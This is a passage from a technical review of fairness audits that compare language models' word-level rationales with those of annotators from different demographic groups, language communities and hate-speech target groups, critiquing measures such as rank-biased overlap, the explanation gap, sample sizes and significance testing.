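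None of these measures uses the order of importance that a person assigns to words. Jørgensen and colleagues asked annotators to rank up to five words per sentence, and compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, developed this measure for lists that may be incomplete or share only some items, such as the results of two search engines. If A_d is the share of the top d items that two lists have in common, then

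RBO = (1 − p) Σ_{d≥1} p^(d−1) A_d

The comparison works like a reader who checks the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and who continues after each step with probability p. Because their annotators ranked about three words per sentence on average, Jørgensen and colleagues set p to 0.68, which puts about 86% of the weight on the first three ranks. They used a version of the measure that extrapolates from short lists.

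In the example, a person who ranks "awesome" first and "helped" second would score 0.32 higher than a person who ranks the same words the other way round, although their token-F1 is identical. Corsi and Urbano (2024) show in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that breaking ties by the same arbitrary rule in both lists, such as putting tied words in alphabetical order, makes the lists look more similar than they are.

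### The explanation gap

Whatever the measure, the last step is to average it for each group and subtract the lowest average from the highest. If m_i is the score on item i and group g has n_g items, then

μ_g = (1/n_g) Σ_i m_i

explanation gap = max_g μ_g − min_g μ_g

The gap focuses on the worst-served group, which is usually what matters for fairness. But the difference between a maximum and a minimum can't be negative, and noise in the averages makes it larger. Suppose six groups are in fact served equally well, each average rests on 152 items, and scores vary between items with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the errors are independent, the expected gap is about 0.05, close to the average of 0.054 that Jakobsen and colleagues report over 16 models. The comparison is rough because the standard deviation is an assumption, and some of the noise would cancel since all groups marked the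 same sentences.

### What else a sound audit needs

An audit can better separate group differences from individual ones if several people from each group mark each item. Jakobsen and colleagues had one person from each group mark each item. If the older annotator marks "helped" and the younger one doesn't, the difference could be due to age or just to those two people. Averaging over many sentences helps, but each person marked about ten, so all of a group's marks on the film reviews came from 26 people, and a few who always mark a single word could shift the group's average. Testing more models doesn't solve this, because every model is compared with the same human marks.

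People don't fully agree about which words matter, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target. In *ERASER*, individual annotators had an F1 of 0.80 against the reference marks for film reviews and 0.65 for common-sense questions. A model rationale that scores 0.65 on the common-sense questions is doing about as well as another person would. For film reviews, true human agreement is probably somewhat lower than 0.80, because the reference was a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks.

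The ceiling may also differ between groups. Suppose people in group A match each other at 0.8 and people in group B at 0.6, while the model's rationales score 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. The model scores 0.1 lower for B, but in both groups it reaches half the score that members reach with each other. Whether that excuses the gap depends on why B's members agree less. They may have marked carelessly or had more varied reasons. If only one person from each group annotates each item, an auditor can't estimate these ceilings.

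A common way to put an interval around each gap is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the data at random with replacement, recomputes the gap, and repeats this many times. Talukdar and colleagues report bootstrap intervals and warn that averages for small groups, such as posts about refugees, are less reliable. Where each annotator marks several texts, the auditor should resample people as well as texts, since one person's marks tend to resemble each other. Even then, if the gap is measured in a way that can't be negative, its interval is a poor test of whether the true gap is zero. A better test is to randomly reassign annotators to groups many times and check how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

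An audit should use more than one attribution method, because the choice of method can change which group appears to be worst served. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method rests on assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent, or about what to compare the input with. They cite an earlier study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For the BERT model that Talukdar and colleagues tested, the group that appeared worst served was refugees under integrated gradients and Jewish people under SHAP.

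Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions. For the methods described here, an auditor would at least need to state the baseline for integrated gradients, the propagation rules for LRP, and how LIME removes words and weights the altered copies.

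## What did the first audit by annotators' age and ethnicity find?

Jakobsen and colleagues found that when models judged the sentiment of reviews, their rationales mostly matched those of older annotators better than those of younger ones. As far as the researchers know, theirs is the first collection of human rationales that also records the annotators' demographics.

After exclusions, the collection contains 7,458 annotations from 744 people. They fall into six groups by age (younger, under 36, or older, over 37) and ethnicity (Black or African American, Latino or Hispanic, or white). Each group had 48 people for the customer reviews (DynaSent), 26 for the film reviews (SST-2) and 50 for the common-sense questions (CoS-E), and nobody worked on more than one dataset.

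The researchers compared these annotators with 16 Transformer models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa. All are encoders, which label text rather than write it, and all have well under a billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset, using the same settings.

### People's reasons differ even when their labels agree

People often marked different words even in texts whose label all six groups agreed on. The researchers compared each group's marks with marks drawn at random from the other five groups, repeating the draw 20 times. On average, White annotators' marks were closest to those of other groups, and young Black annotators' marks were among the furthest away. When the groups were compared in pairs, young Black annotators also had lower agreement with the other groups on both sentiment datasets, but they did not stand out on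 the common-sense questions.

Agreement about which words supported the answer was highest for customer reviews and lowest for the common-sense questions, even though the groups had picked the same answer. One question was "Where would you find people standing in a line outside?" Two people can both answer "bus depot", one because of "people standing" and the other because of "a line outside".

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to age or ethnicity, because only one person from each group marked each text. Other datasets suggest that individuals differ a lot. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on marked words for two hate-speech datasets, using a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.49 in an English dataset with three annotators per post and 0.62 in a Portuguese one with two experts per comment. These figures are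 not split by demographic group. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) also reports that annotators who give identical labels can explain them differently, though it studied only a few people. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, which covers labels rather than reasons, estimates that demographic factors account for about 8% of the variation and that the content of the tweet matters most.

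The result for young Black annotators is harder to dismiss as individual variation, because it appeared in both sentiment datasets, which had different annotators. But it has at least two possible explanations. These annotators may share reasons that other groups tend not to have, or they may vary more among themselves. Either would lower their agreement with everyone else, and probably with any model that picks up on what most people mark. A low match between a model and this group could therefore partly reflect disagreement among the annotators.

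### Whose reasons the models matched

On the two sentiment datasets, the models' rationales matched those of older annotators better than those of younger ones in five of six comparisons (three ethnicities per dataset). The exception was white annotators of film reviews, among whom the younger group had the higher median score. These results come from layer-wise relevance propagation. Attention rollout gave a similar pattern, but its results varied more between models.

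There were no large group differences on the common-sense questions. That result may not carry over to other tasks, partly because people and models had slightly different tasks. People chose among five answers, while the models classified one question-answer pair at a time as true or false.

Jakobsen and colleagues also checked whether models that agree with a group's labels more often match its reasons better, and found no correlation. This claim bears more directly on accuracy parity than any other in the study, since it implies that a good score for a group is weak evidence that the model relies on that group's reasons. The researchers also predict that models will be less robust for groups whose reasons the models match poorly. They did not test this, which would have required measuring errors on new or altered texts.

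The study also doesn't report a significance test for any difference between groups. If age made no difference and each of the six comparisons were a coin toss, older annotators would still come out ahead in at least five of them about 11% of the time. This rough check ignores the size of the differences, but it suggests that the age pattern is weaker evidence than agreement among 16 models might make it seem. The evidence on ethnicity is even less clear. According to the study's summary, models align best with "older and/or white annotators", but the pattern the study describes in most detail is a difference between age groups of the same ethnicity.

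The researchers suggest that young white annotators were an exception because the film reviews come from Rotten Tomatoes, whose more informal language is popular among younger users. If so, young Black and Latino annotators should presumably have had an advantage on the same reviews too, but they didn't.

### Could the gap come from how many words people mark?

In all six age comparisons, the better-matched group also marked more words, so the number of words marked may explain the gap. The appendix lists the average share of words each group marked and the share of women in each group.

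| Annotator group | Words marked, customer reviews | Words marked, film reviews | Words marked, common-sense questions | Women among film-review annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Black | 33.7% | 32.1% | 31.9% | 69% |
| Young Black | 32.5% | 25.1% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Older Latino | 31.5% | 30.7% | 34.1% | 38% |
| Young Latino | 29.8% | 27.8% | 32.2% | 31% |
| Older white | 34.7% | 29.1% | 33.3% | 38% |
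| Young white | 29.1% | 32.7% | 33.6% | 69% |

Random highlights would score roughly the share of words that a group marks. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups would then be about 0.056 for customer reviews, 0.076 for film reviews and 0.022 for the common-sense questions. The average would be 0.051, close to the reported 0.054. The study also found no large group differences on the common-sense questions, where random highlights would produce the smallest gap.

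Overall agreement is also close to random. The models' average token-F1 was 0.29, and the groups marked about 31% of words on average. Random highlights would probably score slightly below 0.31, because people mark far more words in some sentences than in others. The study gives no random baseline, so readers can't tell how much of the measured alignment, or of the gap, reflects the models.

The highlights are probably not random, though. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) reused the sentiment annotations to study whether people explain a choice by contrasting it with an alternative. They merged all annotators' marks by majority vote and compared the merged marks with rationales from RoBERTa-base, also using layer-wise relevance propagation. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, was 0.46 for film reviews and 0.41 for customer reviews. If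 the model and the people each mark 30% of the words, a kappa of 0.46 corresponds to a token-F1 of about 0.62, more than twice the average that Jakobsen and colleagues report.

Several differences in procedure could contribute to this. A majority vote removes much of the variation between individuals, and Eberle and colleagues also set the number of highlighted words separately for each sentence. So the models seem to pick out many of the words people consider important, and the low scores in the original audit may partly reflect noise in individual people's marks. But merging the annotators' marks removes the information about groups, so the higher agreement doesn't show whether the gap between groups is real.

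### Larger and compressed models

Larger models mostly matched people's reasons less well than smaller ones did. Jakobsen and colleagues had expected the opposite, since larger models generally predicted the labels better. With attention rollout, token-F1 fell significantly with model size on all three datasets. With layer-wise relevance propagation, it fell significantly only on customer reviews and rose significantly on the common-sense questions.

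These tests seem to overstate the significance of the correlations. Each correlation pooled the scores for all six groups, which gives 96 data points from only 16 models. A model that matches one group well tends to match the others well too, so the points are far from independent. Depth might also affect the rollout scores, because each additional layer mixes the words further. A larger model could score lower partly because of the attribution method rather than because its reasons are worse.

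The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups was unrelated to model size. The researchers also looked at distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Earlier work had suggested distillation can reduce some biases. The figures below come from layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Model | Token-F1 | Token-F1 gap | IOU-F1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, 6 layers | 0.31 | 0.045 | 0.068 |
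| MiniLM, 12 layers | 0.27 | 0.045 | 0.083 |
| DistilBERT | 0.29 | 0.064 | 0.100 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.36 | 0.065 | 0.069 |
| Average of all 16 models | 0.29 | 0.054 | 0.081 |

Only the smaller MiniLM had a below-average gap on both measures. DistilRoBERTa matched people's reasons best for every group on both sentiment datasets, but its token-F1 gap was larger than average. The researchers conclude that distilled models match people better overall but are not clearly fairer. The finding that they match people better depends heavily on DistilRoBERTa, since one of the other three models scored slightly above average, one at the average, and one below it.

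### Who was left out

The study excluded 185 of its 929 participants, mostly for mismatches in ethnicity but sometimes for a mismatch in age or a failed attention check. Of those excluded, 141 came from the two Latino groups. For the film reviews, the researchers recruited 53 older Latino annotators and kept 26. These exclusions make the Latino results the hardest to generalise.

The groups also differed in ways the study did not balance. Among the film-review annotators, 69% of the young white group were women, compared with 38% of the older white group, so the exception to the age pattern could be related to gender. About a quarter of all participants said they spoke English "well" or "not well" rather than "very well", and the study doesn't break this down by group.

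### Results from newer models

Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) came closest to replicating the audit on larger models, in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*. They gave the film reviews and common-sense questions to GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B, and asked each model for a label and a list of the words that supported it. They compared the answers with those of the original six groups. The figures below are for GPT-OSS-120B without any instruction about whose perspective to take.

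| Annotator group | Same answer, common-sense questions | Token-F1, common-sense questions | Label F1, film reviews | Token-F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Black | 75.2% | 0.532 | 98.3 | 0.611 |
| Young Black | 67.5% | 0.499 | 93.2 | 0.518 |
| Older Latino | 71.2% | 0.558 | 94.1 | 0.568 |
| Young Latino | 67.5% | 0.517 | 97.0 | 0.570 |
| Older white | 74.4% | 0.585 | 97.0 | 0.650 |
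| Young white | 67.1% | 0.539 | 94.4 | 0.584 |

All three models matched older white annotators' reasons best and young Black annotators' reasons worst, on both datasets. The gap was about 0.09 on the common-sense questions and 0.12 to 0.13 on the film reviews, much larger than in the original audit. The models again matched older annotators' reasons better than young annotators' in five of six comparisons, but the exception this time was Latino annotators of film reviews.

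Differences in how many words people marked are a much less likely explanation here. The researchers compare the same list of words from the model with the words each group marked. On the common-sense questions, each of the six groups marked between 31.9% and 34.1% of the words, a difference that seems too small to produce a gap of 0.09.

Disagreement about labels could explain part of the gap, because Yang and colleagues don't mention limiting the comparison to texts that all groups labeled the same way. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with older white annotators about 7 percentage points more often than with young Black annotators. Even if the marked words never overlapped in those extra disagreements, the average overlap for young Black annotators would fall by only about 0.04, less than half the gap.

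Comparing the two older groups avoids most of this problem. On both datasets, all three models matched older Black annotators' labels slightly more often than older white annotators' labels. But in all six cases, they matched the older white annotators' reasons better, by 0.025 to 0.056. This is probably the clearest example in these data of a difference in reasons that label agreement would not reveal.

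The study by Yang and colleagues is not an independent replication, because it reused the original annotations, including any quirks of the annotators. Its confidence intervals are for the effect of the prompt, not for the differences between groups. The models also wrote their rationales as lists on request, and Yang and colleagues caution that these may not reflect what happens inside the models.

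The make-up of the annotator pool can matter. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared language models' labels with those of different demographic groups and found that the models leaned towards majority groups in some datasets and minority groups in others. It concludes that these differences more likely come from the annotators and the data than from the models. Differences between groups in how well models' reasons match their own could also come from the annotators and the data.

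Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model would match a group better if told to answer as one of its members, for example as a 25-year-old African American woman. These personas did not significantly improve the match on either dataset. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the film reviews, the persona whose word choices came closest to those of young Black annotators was a 45-year-old Hispanic woman, and it raised token-F1 only from 0.518 to 0.533.

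As of late 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the audit with new annotators, or to have applied attribution methods to large current models and compared the results across these groups. The later audit by Talukdar and colleagues does test for differences between groups and reports effect sizes, but its groups are the people targeted by hateful posts, and its models are also small encoders.

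Researchers could answer some of the open questions without collecting new data. According to the *Dataset Card for "FairRationales"*, the public release includes an anonymous ID for each annotator, so researchers could test the gaps between groups by shuffling annotators among them. The release also contains the annotations that the study excluded. Many of those came from people recruited as Latino who described themselves as white, and a white annotator of similar age had usually marked the same texts. Comparing these pairs of annotations would give at least a rough idea of how often white annotators agree with each other. The release has very few such pairs for young Black annotators, whose low agreement most needs explaining, because the study excluded only 15 people from that group across all three datasets.

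## Do accuracy gaps and explanation gaps move together in other text tasks?

The audit by age and ethnicity compared reasons only on texts that every group had labelled the same way, so the model was necessarily equally accurate for every group. Studies of other tasks let accuracy differ, so we can ask whether accuracy and rationale alignment are lower for the same groups. Of three such studies, one defines groups by the language of a text, one by the person or state it describes, and one by the people a hateful post targets. Only the language study measured both gaps for the same groups, and it found that they partly matched.

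### Languages

Jørgensen and colleagues define groups by language. They machine-translated their 250 English film-review sentences into Danish and Italian, then corrected about one sentence in six by hand. Two native speakers per language, who knew each sentence's correct label, marked the words that supported it. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English, Danish, Italian or all three, and tested each of the eight fine-tuned models in every language.

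They measured alignment with AUC and rank-biased overlap. AUC is the probability that a word inside the human rationale gets a higher attribution score than a word outside it, where 50% is chance. Rank-biased overlap measures rank agreement.

| Average over the eight models | English | Italian | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.9% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| AUC, SHAP | 68.9% | 69.2% | 67.4% |
| AUC, LIME | 66.2% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
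| Rank agreement, SHAP | 50.9% | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| Rank agreement, LIME | 52.0% | 51.7% | 49.6% |
| Average of the four alignment scores | 59.5% | 59.3% | 57.5% |

The models are 2.1 percentage points more accurate for English than for Italian, but the alignment of their reasons is only 0.2 higher. Danish comes last in every row, so the models are worse for Danish on both measures.

XLM-R was more accurate in English even without English fine-tuning. The version fine-tuned on Danish got 84.8% right in English and 83.4% in Danish, and the version fine-tuned on Italian got 84.2% right in English and 82.6% in Italian. Yet in five of eight comparisons, alignment was higher in the language of the fine-tuning data. Jørgensen and colleagues infer that the English advantage seems to come with more reliance on spurious cues. That seems too strong, since alignment in English was no worse overall than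 in the other languages. The English sentences were also the originals, while the Danish and Italian models learned from machine translations, which could lower accuracy in those languages for reasons unrelated to spurious cues.

The study reports weak correlations between accuracy and alignment, from 0.06 to 0.15. These presumably compare individual sentences, whose alignment scores vary a lot by chance. Correlations between the averages for the 24 combinations of model and language are much higher, from 0.35 to 0.81 depending on the attribution method and the measure.

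Much of this comes from mBERT, which did badly in languages missing from its fine-tuning data. The version fine-tuned on English was 81% accurate in English and 70% in Danish, and its rank agreement under LIME fell from 54% to 42%. For XLM-R, whose accuracy stayed between 81% and 86%, the correlations range only from −0.37 to 0.19. So a model with low accuracy in a language may well also align poorly with people's reasons, but among models with high accuracy, small differences in accuracy are a poor guide to alignment.

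Inconsistent marks probably don't explain the low Danish scores. The two Danish annotators agreed more than the two Italian ones did (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 against 0.64). But with only two annotators per language, differences between the languages could still come from the individual annotators.

Newer models offer a clearer example of similar accuracy with different levels of agreement with human rationales. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, gave the same sentences to four instruction-tuned language models and asked each to list the words behind its answer. Mistral-7B had F1 scores of 0.98 in English, 0.96 in Danish and 0.97 in Italian, but its agreement with human rationales (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian. Most other combinations of model and language had a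 kappa between 0.4 and 0.6.

Mistral is mainly an English model, though, so it may have been worse at following the request in other languages. One of the eight words it listed most often in Italian was "i", which means "the". The English reviews were also probably in the models' training data, which may have raised their accuracy on those reviews.

### Gender and nationality

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, asked whether training a model to be fairer also makes its explanations more plausible, and vice versa. They defined groups by the person or state each text is about. One task was to identify people's occupations from 10,000 short biographies covering five medical occupations. In the training data, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. The other task was to predict which article of the European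 Convention on Human Rights a state had violated, using 4,500 court cases. Here they compared Eastern European defendant states, which account for 80% of the training cases, with all others.

They trained RoBERTa in the standard way and with up to eight alternative methods. Five of these aim at fairness, for example by oversampling male nurses and female surgeons or by replacing "he" and "she" with "they". The other three aim at explainability by splitting the model in two. A selector scores every word, keeps the top k and hides the rest, and a classifier predicts the occupation from the words that remain. For the long court cases, the selector picks paragraphs instead.

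In one variant, a rival classifier makes the prediction from the discarded words, which pushes the selector to leave no useful evidence among them. Another variant adds a classifier that uses all the words, weighted differently, and training reduces the difference in performance between the two classifiers.

The researchers measured accuracy by macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over occupations or articles. They measured alignment by rationale recall, the share of the k words or paragraphs in the reference rationale that also appear in the model's top k.

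| Training method | Biographies: macro-F1, men / women | Gap | Rationale recall | Court cases: macro-F1, Eastern European / other states | Gap | Rationale recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.5 / 87.5 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 83.1 / 83.3 | 0.2 | 48.8 |
| Oversample the rarer group in each class | 83.8 / 87.5 | 3.7 | 47.8 | 83.5 / 81.8 | 2.5 | 50.5 |
| Replace gendered words and names | 82.5 / 86.8 | 4.2 | 48.7 | – | – | – |
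| Oversample, and weight groups by their errors | 84.2 / 86.4 | 2.2 | 48.8 | 83.6 / 80.6 | 3.0 | 49.8 |
| Penalise confident outputs | 85.6 / 86.6 | 1.0 | 49.4 | 84.2 / 87.1 | 2.9 | 49.9 |
| Penalise easily predicted successes | 84.5 / 86.4 | 1.9 | 45.5 | 84.1 / 83.6 | 0.5 | 49.2 |
| Selector, basic version | 82.2 / 83.9 | 1.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 / 81.3 | 0.6 | 57.1 |
| Selector with a rival on discarded text | 81.8 / 85.0 | 3.1 | 44.3 | 83.3 / 80.8 | 2.5 | 54.0 |
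| Selector with a second classifier on all text | 82.4 / 85.4 | 3.0 | 50.7 | 82.6 / 83.4 | 0.8 | 50.9 |

All figures average three training runs, so a gap can exceed the difference between the two group scores beside it.

On the biographies, every alternative lowered rationale recall, including the three designed to produce better explanations. Only the penalty on confident outputs narrowed the gender gap by at least a point. On the court cases, the selectors raised recall by 2 to 8 points, but the gap between states grew under every method. Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent.

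Across the methods in the table, the correlation between gap and recall is close to zero, at −0.05 for the nine methods tested on biographies and −0.08 for the eight tested on court cases. But with so few methods, a moderate true correlation could easily produce such figures. Many of the differences are also small enough to be random variation between runs. Under standard training, for instance, the gender gap of 2.0 had a standard deviation of 1.2 between runs.

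A bigger limitation is that Brandl and colleagues never report alignment separately for men and women, or for the two groups of states. They compare an accuracy gap with average alignment, so they don't measure an explanation gap. A model's reasons could match human reasons much better for biographies of men than for biographies of women, and the recall column would not show it.

The data would hardly support a comparison of alignment by gender. Eberle and colleagues collected human rationales for only 100 biographies, from three annotators each. If those biographies were spread evenly over the occupations and followed the gender split in the training data, about two would describe male nurses and three female surgeons. Annotators also agreed most on biographies of dentists and least on those of physicians. Since the gender split differs by occupation, an apparent gender difference in alignment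 might really be a difference between dentists and physicians.

The rationales for the court cases have a different weakness. Software extracted them, so overlap with them is at best indirect evidence that a lawyer would accept the model's reasons. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a legal expert reviewed passages that extraction methods had selected from cases at the same court, and usually found that they neither supported the outcome nor were sufficient to establish it. Some passages broke off mid-sentence and lost a key fact.

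### When reliance on gender does show in accuracy

In a control experiment, Brandl and colleagues also made gender a nearly perfect clue to occupation. They removed biographies from the training data until every psychologist and nurse was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. The test set still included male nurses and female surgeons. For comparison, they also made a training set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

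| Training data and method | Macro-F1, men | Macro-F1, women | Gap | F1, male nurses | F1, female surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, standard | 45.9 | 34.6 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| Skewed, gendered words and names replaced | 81.7 | 82.1 | 0.4 | 61.5 | 69.1 |
| Skewed, oversampling and group weights | 53.5 | 60.6 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 48.5 |
| Skewed, confident outputs penalised | 48.7 | 50.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 38.7 |
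| Skewed, predictable successes penalised | 45.7 | 47.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| Balanced, standard | 83.6 | 84.4 | 0.8 | 76.9 | 73.9 |

The standard model did not correctly identify any male nurses. Layer-wise relevance propagation matched these errors: "Mrs." and "she" counted in favour of "nurse", "he" counted against it, and "she" counted against "surgeon". Replacing the gendered words and names in both training and test data mostly solved the problem, which confirms that the model had been relying on them.

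The errors were visible because the test set included people who didn't fit the pattern. If the test biographies had been as skewed as the training data, relying on gender would probably have raised the model's score.

Even with a suitable test set, the gap between men and women can hide the problem. The skewed model with a penalty on confident outputs had a gap of only 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 for the standard model trained on the original data. An auditor who looked only at that gap would rate the skewed model as slightly fairer, although it got every male nurse wrong. The gap was small because the model failed men and women about equally often, in different occupations. Its low overall score would reveal the problem here, but a milder skew might not lower the score enough to attract attention.

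The original data show a milder version of this. The average gap was 2.0 points, but Brandl and colleagues report that scores for female surgeons and male nurses were up to 25% lower than for male surgeons and female nurses. Equal overall accuracy for men and women therefore doesn't rule out reliance on gender, so an auditor also needs to compare men and women within each occupation.

Models that encoded less information about gender didn't always have smaller gender gaps either. A second classifier, trained to guess gender from each model's internal representations, was right 93.2% of the time for the standard model and 65.4% for the model trained without gendered words and names. Yet the model trained without them had the largest gender gap in the main experiment, at 4.2 points. A model may encode a person's gender without using it to choose an occupation, so this test measures what information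 is available and only indirectly what the model relies on.

### Targets of hate speech

Unlike Brandl and colleagues, Talukdar and colleagues measured an explanation gap, in this case between the groups that hateful posts target. The posts come from *HateXplain*, a dataset that Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) assembled from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the groups it was about. For hateful and offensive posts, they also marked the words that justified the label, on average about five and a half per post.

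Normal posts have no rationales, so the explanation gap covers only hateful and offensive posts. It therefore can't show when a detector flags a harmless post because it mentions a minority, one of the best-known failures of such detectors.

Under integrated gradients, Talukdar and colleagues report explanation gaps of 0.08 for BERT, 0.06 for RoBERTa and 0.03 for a version of RoBERTa trained with their own method. The method adds two components to the classifier. One predicts for each word whether people marked it. The other, called the adversary, tries to guess the targeted group from the model's summary of the post. Training adjusts the main network to minimise

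L_task + 0.2 × L_rat − 0.5 × L_adv

where L_task is the usual cost of wrong labels, L_rat is the cost of wrongly predicting the marked words, and L_adv is the adversary's cost of guessing the wrong group. The minus sign means that the main network benefits when the adversary fails, while the adversary itself trains to succeed. The network therefore learns to remove information about the group from its summary.

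This formula doesn't include the explanation gap. The researchers couldn't add it directly because it involves a maximum over groups and depends on the attribution method. They expected that a summary with less information about the group would also make explanations more even, and they tested this by training versions with each component alone.

| Version of RoBERTa | Accuracy | Alignment (AUPRC), integrated gradients | Explanation gap, integrated gradients | Explanation gap, SHAP |
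|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| With rationale supervision | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| With the adversary | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| With both | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

Rationale supervision mostly improved average alignment, and the adversary mostly narrowed the gap. If this holds up, teaching a model to use the words people mark does little by itself to make its explanations equally good for every group.

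There are reasons to doubt the exact figures. In a separate experiment that varied the weight on the adversary, Talukdar and colleagues treat a weight of zero as equivalent to rationale supervision alone. That run had a gap of 0.061 and an accuracy of 78.4%, but the table reports 0.052 and 75.6% for rationale supervision alone. The 0.009 difference in the gap between these supposedly identical versions is larger than the 0.006 by which rationale supervision reduced it. All models used a single random seed, so the study gives no estimate of how much results vary between runs.

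The reported gaps also don't quite match the scores for individual groups. Under integrated gradients, BERT scored highest on posts about women (0.58) and lowest on posts about refugees (0.47), a gap of 0.11 rather than the reported 0.08.

| Model | Integrated gradients: stated gap | Gap from the group scores | p-value | SHAP: stated gap | Gap from the group scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
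| BERT | 0.08 | 0.11 | below 0.00001 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| RoBERTa | 0.06 | 0.05 | below 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.071 |
| RoBERTa with both components | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.041 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

After the correction, the gap still shrinks from BERT to RoBERTa to the full method. Whether the groups differ significantly depends on the attribution method. Under SHAP, the difference is not significant for any of the three models, including the two that had no special training.

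The SHAP result is weak evidence against a gap because the researchers ran SHAP, which is slow, on only 1,400 rows, compared with 26,721 for integrated gradients. The difference between BERT's best and worst groups was nearly the same under both methods (0.24 and 0.26 standard deviations). But the p-values for integrated gradients are probably too low, because the test treats repeated scores for one post as independent. Each post got a separate row for every annotator and target, so the 26,721 rows came from only 10,963 posts.

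Those posts seem to include the ones the models trained on. Average alignment was only slightly lower on test posts than on training posts (0.58 versus 0.60 for the full method), but Talukdar and colleagues don't report the gap on test posts alone. They also don't report what share of words people marked in posts about each group. That share affects AUPRC and could account for part of the gap.

### The missing accuracy figures

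Talukdar and colleagues argue that fair predictions don't guarantee fair explanations. Testing that claim requires each model's accuracy on posts about each group, but they report only overall accuracy and scores for the three labels. It is therefore unclear whether any of their models were equally accurate across groups. BERT, for example, might have been less accurate on posts about refugees as well as having an explanation gap.

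Their main evidence is that RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT and still had an explanation gap. But the gap shrinks every time overall accuracy rises, both in the comparison of the three models and in the table of components. On their own, these figures suggest that accuracy and the explanation gap improve together, at least until the adversary gets a very large weight.

Overall accuracy is uncertain as well. The study gives RoBERTa's accuracy as 69.2% in the main comparison, 84% in the table on alignment and 74.8% in the table of components. The 84% may include posts from the training data, but the other two figures appear to describe the same kind of model on the same test. The full method improved accuracy by 7.0 points if 69.2% is right, or by 1.5 points if 74.8% is right. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir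 and colleagues, 2025) lists accuracies of 69.0% to 70.4% for BERT models on this dataset, which are closer to the 69.2% figure.

The missing figures would have been easy to produce. Mathew and colleagues had already evaluated models on this dataset using an existing measure, subgroup AUC. Subgroup AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher toxicity score to a toxic post about a community than to a normal post about the same community. *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (2022) reports subgroup AUC for each of ten target groups.

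Two experiments on the same dataset report both subgroup AUC, averaged over communities, and overall alignment with human rationales. In one, Eilertsen and colleagues trained BERT to direct its attention to the words people had marked. As they increased the weight on this goal, the share of posts on which the model's rationale substantially overlapped with the human one (IOU-F1) rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while subgroup AUC stayed between 0.711 and 0.722. They measured alignment on the same attention weights they had trained, so the improvement may be partly cosmetic.

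Mathew and colleagues had earlier trained BERT's attention on human rationales too, with almost the opposite result. Subgroup AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.807, while token-F1 between the attention weights and the human rationales fell from 0.497 to 0.411. Token-F1 also fell slightly, from 0.468 to 0.452, when the explanations came from LIME, which doesn't use the attention weights. So on this dataset, alignment and performance on posts about the targeted communities have each improved without the other. Neither experiment has reported alignment scores for each community, so they can't show whether the communities with the least accurate predictions also get the least plausible explanations.

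## Can an explanation be trusted to show what a model relies on?

Rationale audits measure plausibility, but showing what a model relies on also requires faithful highlights. Without them, a model that uses good evidence may get a low overlap score because the attribution method missed that evidence, and a model that uses bad evidence may get a high score because the method highlighted sensible words instead.

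### Faithful explanations that experts reject

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* tested the same explanations for both properties. A classifier predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and two methods extracted the passages behind each prediction. To test faithfulness, the researchers kept only those passages (sufficiency) and then removed them (comprehensiveness). If x is the full text, R the extracted rationale and ŷ the predicted outcome, then

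sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | R))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without R))

Suppose the classifier gives its prediction a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.85 on the passages alone and 0.3 without them. Sufficiency is then 0.95 and comprehensiveness 0.6, before the researchers rescale both scores against a fully masked text.

The passages did well on such measures, although a legal expert usually rejected them. The classifier may use poor evidence, or the explanation method may have picked the wrong passages. An audit that reports only the overlap with human marks can't distinguish between these explanations.

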